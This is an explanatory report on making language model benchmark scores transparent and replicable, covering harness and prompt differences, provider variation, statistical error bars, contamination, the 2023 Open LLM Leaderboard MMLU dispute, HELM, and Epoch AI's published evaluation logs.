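# Transparent and Replicable Benchmarks for Tracking Language Model Capability over Time

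## What a benchmark score is and what it takes to repeat one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next), the tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or jobs on a computer, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and people track how fast models are improving by arranging the scores by date.

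Benchmarking is older than language models. In 1987 a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the AI methods of the day could not beat simple statistical ones, which contributed to the loss of funding for the field. Interest in the field returned after a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts both episodes as it introduces the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

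Agreement on how to run benchmarks has come slowly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". Inconsistent practices matter most when tracking trends. Scores from 2023 and 2026 belong on the same chart only if someone ran both models in the same way, or can show that the differences do not matter.

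### One item, from prompt to percentage

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is a good example because so little in it can vary. Each item (one question or task in a benchmark) has four possible answers. Evaluators run it with a harness, the software that sends items to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their developers, compares the default settings of four popular harnesses.

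| Harness | Wording around the item | System message (standing instruction) | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for step-by-step thinking; no set answer format | None | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
| simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | Asks for the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
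| openbench | Asks for a last line with the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The prompt template is the wording around the item, and with older models it could greatly affect the score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested several models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, with two common templates. One lists the options and asks for a letter. The other, the "cloze" style, omits the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze style and 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing yields. Mistral's lead over Falcon was 9.9 points in the cloze style and 46.5 with letters. Many technical reports omit which template was used.

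An evaluator can use one prompt template for every model or the best one for each. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union say that scoring should always be the same across models, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. The choice is difficult when tracking a trend over several years, because a template that suited the models of 2023 may underrate those of 2026, while a new template for each model makes the scores less comparable. Either policy is defensible if the evaluator publishes the exact prompts.

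Repeating a score also requires knowing the sampling settings. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and software draws one. Temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely piece, while top_p and top_k exclude unlikely pieces. Newer models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they produce before answering, and every run has a length limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists the settings behind published scores of open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on one mathematics exam, and finds no common standard for temperature, top_p or even the harness.

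The model then answers the questions. The evaluator has to publish the model's snapshot, meaning its exact, dated version, and the company that served it. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several open-weight models through different providers, kept everything else constant, and got different scores. Some providers cut answers off early. Others returned errors because of traffic limits, and the experiment counted those errors as wrong answers. One never received the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so low, medium and high effort performed alike. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation for open models, and the problem is worst in the weeks after a release, when demand for scores is highest.

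The harness must extract a letter from the model's answer, usually by searching for a text pattern. If the pattern matches only "Answer: C", a model that writes "I would pick (C)" gets no credit for a correct choice, so researchers should publish the extraction code too. Scoring a letter is simple. When the answer is a program, the harness runs tests on the code. A second language model often judges open-ended answers, and the choice of judge can change the score noticeably.

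Evaluators also have to choose how to average results. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which different harnesses have given the same models different scores, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over all items instead of averaging the 57 subject scores changes the result by several percentage points. Reports often omit which method they used. If a model answers each item several times, the evaluator can take the mean, take the majority answer, or credit the item when any attempt succeeds, and each method measures something different.

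Some benchmarks give the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, instead of a question. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and act in several steps. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The computers used to run a benchmark also affect scores. When Anthropic engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Their scores also differed from the official leaderboard because their system stopped any task as soon as it exceeded its allotted resources.

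The International Network's list of what to record therefore covers the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts, the sampling and scoring settings, and full logs of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines three terms. A team repeats a result when it gets its own result again. Another team reproduces the result if it uses the first team's materials to get it, and replicates the result if it uses its own. Older computing papers may use the last two terms the other way round, as ACM did until 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines these two terms in nearly the same way as ACM does now, with reproduction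 requiring the same data and code and replication requiring new data.

To try to reproduce a benchmark result, researchers run the same items on the same model snapshot with the same code and settings. To try to replicate it, they write a new harness or collect new questions and look for the same finding. Replication is harder to achieve and more informative, because errors in the code or questions that were replaced will not carry over.

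ACM's definitions require a repeat to obtain the same measurement "with stated precision", and there is little hope of an exact match with commercial models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most of the providers in its tests, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not let users fix the random seed, the number that makes a model's random draws repeatable. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee identical answers after a provider changes its machines. The International Network notes that setting the temperature to zero does not fully solve the problem either, because the way a provider batches requests also affects the output. A second run will normally give a slightly different score, so the evaluator has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

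Sometimes outside researchers cannot run a model. According to Biderman and colleagues, when Meta's researchers published the first Llama models, they had to copy the scores for Google's PaLM and for Chinchilla from those models' technical reports. Neither model was publicly available, so Meta could not evaluate them on the same harness as Llama.

A run is transparent if others can inspect what the evaluators did, and replicable if others can get the result again. If a company publishes every prompt, answer and score from a run and later withdraws the model, outsiders can still read the answers, find extraction errors and recompute the average, but they cannot run the model again. A score can also be replicated without the developers' logs. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its independent runs, and most aligned closely.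 The comparison required only published scores and access to the models. Such agreement is good evidence that a score is sound, but when scores disagree, evaluators need the logs and code to find out why.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose that a model would correctly answer a share p of all questions of some kind, and that a benchmark contains n of these questions, drawn independently. Each item scores 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). The standard error of the average, roughly the typical distance between the score and p, is then

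SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. For a model that gets 80% on 198 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 74% to 86%.

If a second model scores 85%, its standard error is 2.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 3.8 points. By the usual convention, a gap counts as more than chance only if it exceeds 1.96 times that, or 7.5 points, so the five-point gap between these models falls well short. With this method, the test would need about 440 items to tell 80% from 85%. The same arithmetic explains why Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences on GPQA Diamond when gpt-oss averaged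 anywhere from 74% to 80% under different prompts and temperatures.

The 198 items can be treated as the whole test or as a sample of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, calls performance on exactly these items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The formula above suits generalized accuracy. It gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of items adds no uncertainty. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims that models are getting better at science are about generalized accuracy, so the wider interval is the right one for them.

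Chance enters in two places, and repeated runs deal with only one of them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise (the model answers the same item differently on different occasions) and data noise (another equally good set of items would have been easier or harder). If the model answers every item K times and the evaluator averages, the variance of the score becomes

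(data variance + prediction variance/K)/n.

Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. A second answer per item then removes a third of the total variance, and four answers per item remove half. More answers can never remove more than two thirds, because the rest is data noise, which only more items can reduce. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise, which averaging would have removed, into data noise.

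Comparing two models item by item helps in another way. Models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the luck in the choice of items affects both and cancels in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The earlier scores of 80% and 85% correspond to 158 and 168 correct answers out of 198. If the models disagree on only 20 items, with the better one right on 15 and the other on 5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points and the gap is statistically significant. If they disagree on 50 items, split 30 to 20, the standard error is 3.6 points and the gap could be due to chance. Because the overall scores are the same in both cases, this stronger comparison requires each model's result on every item, which is a good practical reason to publish more than a percentage.

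Pairing and averaging can greatly reduce the gap needed to tell two models apart. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points if single runs are compared without pairing. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. For a 198-item test with pairing, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per item instead of one cuts the smallest gap the test would detect four times out of five from 13.2 points to 7.5. The two calculations use different assumptions, and Miller's sets a stricter criterion, but both show that small improvements on small tests are hard to confirm. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs roughly 1,000 items to detect a 3-point gap four times out of five.

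The formula also assumes that items are independent, which is not true of a reading test with many questions on each passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard method usually gives error bars that are much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items, and they recommend other methods for that range. None of these calculations accounts for systematic errors. If a harness misreads one answer format, repeating the run many times will make the score more precise but won't correct it.

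### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

Contamination means test items or their answers have entered a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on huge collections of text from the web, where popular benchmarks are posted. The usual sign is that the model scores lower on newly written questions of the same type.

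A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The standard error hides this problem. At 95% on 198 items it is only 1.5 points, smaller than at 80%, yet the score is less informative about capability because even a large improvement in the model can add only a few points. *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates this effect with a toy model that converts scores on a hard mathematics benchmark into a general capability scale. A score of 50% locates a model on that scale to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4 points. The exact curves depend on heavy simplification, but any benchmark with a maximum score will flatten out in this way.

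Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly, so researchers need indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic kinds. Across models, scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). A test of mathematical reasoning can fall short if its questions come from an exam that forbids calculators. Those questions contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

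That example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review and the largest study on the subject. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and how its makers supported their claims.

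Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of these definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% included a comparison with human performance. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so the rest gave readers no guide to which differences might be due to chance.

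The counts describe only what articles reported, and a benchmark can be valid without a written justification or invalid with one. Agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 articles that two people coded (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers now quote most. Even so, the way articles were coded is unlikely to explain gaps this wide in the field's most selective venues.

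### Open items and private items

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as their worked example and judge it a generally valid measure of its subject. They think contamination has probably raised its scores over the years, because models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind. They would have added a set of problems that the makers never release.

If a benchmark's items are public, anyone can look for wrong answer keys, judge whether the questions fit the claim, and run the test on a new model without asking permission. But developers can also train on public items, deliberately or not, and a model with web access may find the answers during the run. Keeping the items private protects the score from these problems but prevents outsiders from checking the items, so readers must trust whoever holds them about both their quality and how the test was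 run. Publishing full logs also makes the items public, since a complete record of a run contains every question in it.

Governments have begun to hold test data that model developers have not seen. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on such data, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Other benchmark makers publish some items and keep the rest private, or replace the questions at intervals, which protects the new scores but makes them harder to compare with the old.

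A private benchmark also becomes less secret with use, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending it the questions. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service is often the best reference for how its model should perform, but that evaluators with private benchmarks may avoid it because other providers offer better data security guarantees.

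## One test, several scores: MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models, opened the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of them. The company's researchers had found it nearly impossible to compare published models, because developers released scores without code and often tuned the prompts to suit their own model. Every model on the leaderboard answered the same questions in the same order through the same software. By June, people were disputing one of the leaderboard's scores.

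Meta's paper reported that LLaMA-65B scored over 63% on MMLU. The leaderboard gave it about 49% and ranked it below Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and that another researcher, Yao Fu, ran MMLU with plain prompts and found that LLaMA scored higher than Falcon.

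The leaderboard ran on a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley published with the test. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had written a third program for the same questions as part of HELM, its evaluation suite. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published that June, compares eight models under all three programs.

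| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The original code came within a point of Meta's published score, and HELM gave a similar score. Only EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. The implementation also affected the gaps between models, which matters for tracking progress. LLaMA-65B scored 28.5 points higher than LLaMA-7B under the original code, but only 14.6 points higher under the harness.

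### How a model can be both right and wrong

All three programs give the model the same questions, with small differences in wording. One question in the US foreign policy section is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer is A, that it damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism. The original code starts the prompt with a line naming the subject. HELM keeps that line and adds the word "Question:", while EleutherAI's harness drops the line and puts "Choices:" before the options. All three programs include five solved examples before the question.

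The programs differ more in how they determine the model's answer. The original code compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. HELM lets the model write and checks whether it has written the right letter. The version of EleutherAI's harness used for the first leaderboard scores compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, such as "D. It reduced global use of the US dollar".

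The three can disagree, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and gives 30% to "It", the first word of every answer. Suppose also that, after a letter, the model gives each word of that letter's answer a probability of one half. The probability of a complete answer is then the letter's probability, halved once for every word.

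| Option | Probability of the letter | Words in the answer | Probability of the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 20% | 12 | 0.005% |
| B | 15% | 11 | 0.007% |
| C | 10% | 10 | 0.010% |
| D | 5% | 8 | 0.020% |

The original code marks the model right, because A is the most probable letter. HELM marks it wrong, because the model writes "It". EleutherAI's harness also marks it wrong, because D scores highest only by being short. An evaluator can correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the pieces of text. With these numbers, A then scores highest.

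After five examples, models mostly reply with a letter, which is probably why the original code and HELM stayed within 2.4 points of each other on all eight models. Scoring complete answers changed the results far more, lowering LLaMA-65B's score by nearly 15 points but raising that of EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B from about guessing level to 33.3%. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, examined GPT-NeoX's output on such tests and found that the model failed to follow the lettered format even where it could do the task. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 72.4% in the cloze style and 26.5% with letters. With weaker models, a lettered test therefore partly measures whether they can use the format. Some of the apparent growth in knowledge from one generation of models to the next may come from learning to answer with a letter.

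A fault in the harness may also have lowered LLaMA's score. In the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the version in use had a problem with tokenization, the splitting of text into the pieces a model reads. The user said a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average.

Hugging Face was unsure which method was best. The one with the highest average score might show the most of what models can do, but limiting a model to four letters gives it a hint and perhaps helps weak models too much. Limiting the choices this way also requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models do not always reveal. Meanwhile, volunteers had rewritten the harness's MMLU code to match the original, so Hugging Face adopted the new version and reran the leaderboard.

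### One harness for every developer

If everyone used one harness, disputes like this would be rarer. EleutherAI's harness can run almost any benchmark. Users choose which benchmarks to run, and the developers supply default settings for each one. A researcher who reports the harness version and the configuration file gives another team most of what it needs to reproduce a score. The harness can also save every answer for later inspection.

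Biderman and colleagues choose defaults by following whatever procedure model developers agree on, if there is one. Otherwise they use the benchmark's official code, then any procedure that evaluators agree on, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They put developers first for practical reasons. Developers are hard to persuade, many keep their models closed so that others have to copy their settings, and most users will follow them anyway. Following developers makes new scores easier to compare with published ones, but it also lets the companies whose models are being tested influence how the test works.

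People can also tailor models to a shared harness. Biderman and colleagues describe people fine-tuning models to match the leaderboard's format, even the separators used in particular versions of the harness. This would raise a model's ranking without adding to its knowledge.

The harness also changes over time. Hugging Face used a single version for the leaderboard so that every model was evaluated the same way, while EleutherAI kept changing how some tasks worked. By 2024, people running the current version were getting different results from the leaderboard's.

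### One set of tests for every model

Even when two models are run with identical software, their results can't be compared unless they have been given the same tests. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, set out to fix this with HELM, which covers 30 models from 12 organisations and 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a type of text and a language. Before their work, the average model had results on 17.9% of those scenarios, even counting results that other researchers had obtained later and under any conditions. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common.

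HELM raised the figure to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models accounted for the rest. The team used the same prompts for all models and published every prompt and reply. Including 26 more specialised scenarios, the work took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does badly with their standard prompts may do well with others. They cite one model whose accuracy on one scenario ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the prompt.

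Developers nevertheless kept choosing their own methods. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU using a technique in which the model reasons before it answers, and compared this with GPT-4's score from ordinary prompting with five examples. With ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this as one reason for rerunning the whole test on 25 models.

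Eighteen of the 25 models scored within two points of their developers' figures. But all eight closed models scored lower than their developers reported, by as much as 5.0 points for Claude 2.1, while 13 of the 17 open-weight models scored slightly higher. Chance cannot explain gaps of four or five points on a test this long, since Biderman and colleagues' margins of error on MMLU were all below one point. Developers may have picked settings that favoured their own models, or HELM's standard prompt may have suited the closed models poorly. For GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the developers had also tested internal snapshots that outsiders could not run.

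Mai and Liang could not use the same prompt for every model either. Anthropic's service rejected any request to Claude 2 that did not follow its own conversation format, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. They had also given up comparing probabilities, because many companies, including Anthropic for Claude 3, no longer supplied them.

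### Revision in 2024, closure in 2025

In June 2024, after evaluating more than 7,500 models, Hugging Face replaced every test on the leaderboard. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and two other tests. Some models showed signs of contamination, because developers had included two of the benchmarks in the fine-tuning data. There were also mistakes in MMLU's answers and in the code for GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The harness stopped reading a model's answer at a colon, so some capable models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K.

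The six new tests included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. Hugging Face also changed how it averaged them, so that guessing earned nothing:

normalized score = 100 × (raw score − chance score)/(100 − chance score).

Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25. Random guessing would score about 50 on the second test, and the new formula counts that as zero, so A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes zero. The averages are now 2 and 5, and B leads. Under the new tests and formula, the top model averaged 43. Hugging Face kept the old results in an archive, but the 2023 and 2024 averages measured different things.

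The new version's mathematics test also had a fault. Models had to end with a set sentence containing the answer, which the software then had to convert into a standard form. It rejected correct answers that appeared in a box, as DeepSeek's models usually wrote them, and failed to recognise 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal. The maintainers noticed because Qwen models scored far below what their developer, Alibaba, had reported. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that they changed three lines of code and rescored all 3,751 models submitted since the revision. The average rose by 4.66 points. Qwen's scores more than doubled, DeepSeek's almost tripled, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, though the top four kept their places. The same code had scored every model for eight months, but it had been unfair to those that wrote their answers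 in forms it did not recognise.

The leaderboard closed a month later, in March 2025, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. In the announcement on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw pointed readers to other leaderboards and argued that sharing the work across the community was more sustainable than relying on one company. A user replied that small developers now had nowhere to measure their models against others. Many of the suggested replacements evaluated other kinds of systems, such as models that handle images or agents that use tools.

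HELM has since stopped growing too. It entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Its code and results remain public, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, but Stanford plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards, so its record of how models compare ends there.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, develops an open-source harness called *Inspect*. Evaluators build a test from ready-made parts for prompting, tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model, then read the results in a log viewer. The institute also offers over 200 pre-built evaluations, and it was still releasing new versions in late September 2026. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on Inspect. Such software makes it easier to keep settings constant and publish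 them, but changing the harness can still shift scores, so METR, another independent evaluator, has compared two harnesses.

### The same model on different companies' computers

None of this software controls the computers that run a model, and evaluators of open-weight models commonly pay a hosting company to run them. In Epoch AI's comparison of 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at the best provider and below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The two lowest-scoring providers, Mancer and AtlasCloud, returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong in this experiment, but it normally resolves them before reporting a score. The low scores therefore show what a careless evaluator might publish more than how well GLM-4.6 reasons.

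Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and the services that host them, ran a similar test in August 2025. It gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam, 32 times at each provider, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025) lists the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six providers reached 93.3%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI, which specialises in compressed versions of models, 36.7%. Azure's median run got four fewer questions right than the leaders'.

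Azure scored lower because it ran the model with an old version of vLLM, the software that serves the model. That version ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure scored 93.3% too. An evaluator who had tested gpt-oss through Azure before and after the fix would have seen a 13-point improvement in a model that had not changed. Amazon scored 80.0% in the same update, with no public explanation. OpenAI now publishes a test that hosting companies can run to check their set-up, and Artificial Analysis continues to compare providers of the model.

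Even without such faults, the choice of serving program affects scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy often differed by several percentage points from one program to another. The share of questions on which two programs produced different answers was often larger than the difference in their scores, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. No program was best for every model, so evaluators cannot solve the problem by agreeing on the most accurate one. Yet in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as under the reference program, mainly because their scores were far apart.

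## Publishing every run: Epoch AI's logs and the Every Eval Ever database

Stanford published every prompt and reply from HELM's runs, but it no longer adds new models. Epoch AI keeps a similar record for current models. It opened its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024 with results on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems from a set of school competition mathematics (Epoch AI, 2024). *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes how Epoch AI rebuilt the system three months later to store the result on each question as well as the average.

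The hub combines Epoch AI's own benchmark runs with results from official leaderboards or the original publications, which it often uses because the tests would cost too much to run. The benchmarks Epoch AI runs itself include a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath (a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems) and the hub's original two. For these runs it uses Inspect, leaves the system message empty and keeps each model's default temperature. It runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times. The error bars on the hub's charts extend one standard error either way, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

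Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main AI companies, but it also tests small models, older models and the best open-weight ones. Readers can open the logs of GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot and of much later models. The hub has no runs of models that companies kept private, such as Google's PaLM. New results often appear on the day a model is released. Open-weight models can take longer because Epoch AI has to find a hosting company that serves the model properly. It checks this by trying to match known scores.

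### What a log contains

For each question, the log shows the prompt, the model's reply, the score and how the harness determined it. It also shows the length of the text and the request sent to the model's servers, including its settings. Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, so keeping this record takes evaluators little extra work, though publishing it is harder.

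Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, before they can open a log, so that the questions stay out of training data. This reduces accidental contamination but cannot stop a person from copying the questions. The logs for MATH Level 5 are unavailable because of discussions about copyright. For FrontierMath, outsiders can read only the logs for ten public questions, so they had no way to find errors in the private problems. Epoch AI now puts the error rate in the benchmark's first version at 43% for its three lower tiers and 40% for the top one.

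Epoch AI publishes code that is the same as, or very close to, what it ran. In February 2025 it planned to release the exact version used for each run soon, but in November 2026 its website still described this as a future plan.

### Tracing a surprising score

Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, although random guessing would average 25%. A guesser's score on the 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation even for one run. An outsider can look for the cause by opening the log and reading the replies that scored zero. Epoch AI gives credit only for answers in a set format, which this model often failed to use. A model that guessed at random and used the right format 60% of the time would average 15%. Two Mistral models scored 15% and 13% for the same reason.

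If the replies are in the right form, the outsider can check whether they are complete. Empty or truncated replies suggest a fault at the hosting company. Epoch AI found that some companies enforced a lower length limit than they advertised, and that some replies ran past a ten-minute time limit or repeated one passage until they ran out of space. Running the same questions through another company would test whether the original host is at fault.

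Even when replies are complete and correctly scored, the score can depend on the interface used to send the request, as well as on the settings. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated customers, between its own interface and the widely used Chat Completions format. Epoch AI uses Chat Completions for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface.

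Sometimes the cause of a difference between two scores cannot be traced because only one side has published its log. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Both scores come from the same test, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. Epoch AI suspects different settings but cannot identify them, since those who publish scores often omit the prompt and temperature.

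With two sets of logs, researchers can diagnose differences in scores more precisely. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. They could not compare scores on one benchmark because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions selected different questions. On a reasoning test, the official replies from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real replies with low scores. On a test of factual knowledge, about 8% of the scores differed, which random sampling could explain. Some smaller differences remained unexplained.

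### A common format for everyone's results

The team converted both sets of logs to the same format to compare them. *Every Eval Ever* introduces that format, in which each record describes one run, and a public database of results that use it. Researchers from IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and many other institutions built the format and database together.

| Part of the record | What it contains |
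|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and their relationship to the developer; whether the score comes from a run or a publication |
| Model | The developer, the model's name, and the hosting company or software that served it |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples and other generation settings |
| Results | The measure used, its range, whether higher is better, and the uncertainty |
| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, replies, reference answers and scores, plus an agent's use of tools |

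Software converts logs from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. Contributors also add scores from papers and leaderboards, which seldom give every setting, so the database accepts incomplete records. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, and corrections are added separately. LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores can therefore both stay in the database, with the reason for the difference visible beside them.

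In May 2026 the database listed 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with more than 200,000 results from 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of results at about 230,000. These counts include many duplicate names. Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a tool, described in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), that draws on the database and merges names for the same model or benchmark. They counted 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Merging requires care when tracking change over time, because "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" may or may not refer to the same snapshot.

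### What the records leave out

Only 2% of the results in the database name the platform that served the model, even though the choice of platform can change a score by tens of points. IBM Research reports this figure alongside one for temperature, which is given less than 25% of the time, but the two are averaged differently. The 2% counts every result equally. The temperature figure, 23%, is an average across the 31 formats, with each format weighted equally regardless of size. Averaged that way, the platform is named 27% of the time. Reuel and colleagues instead counted individual combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and found no temperature for 93.9% of them.

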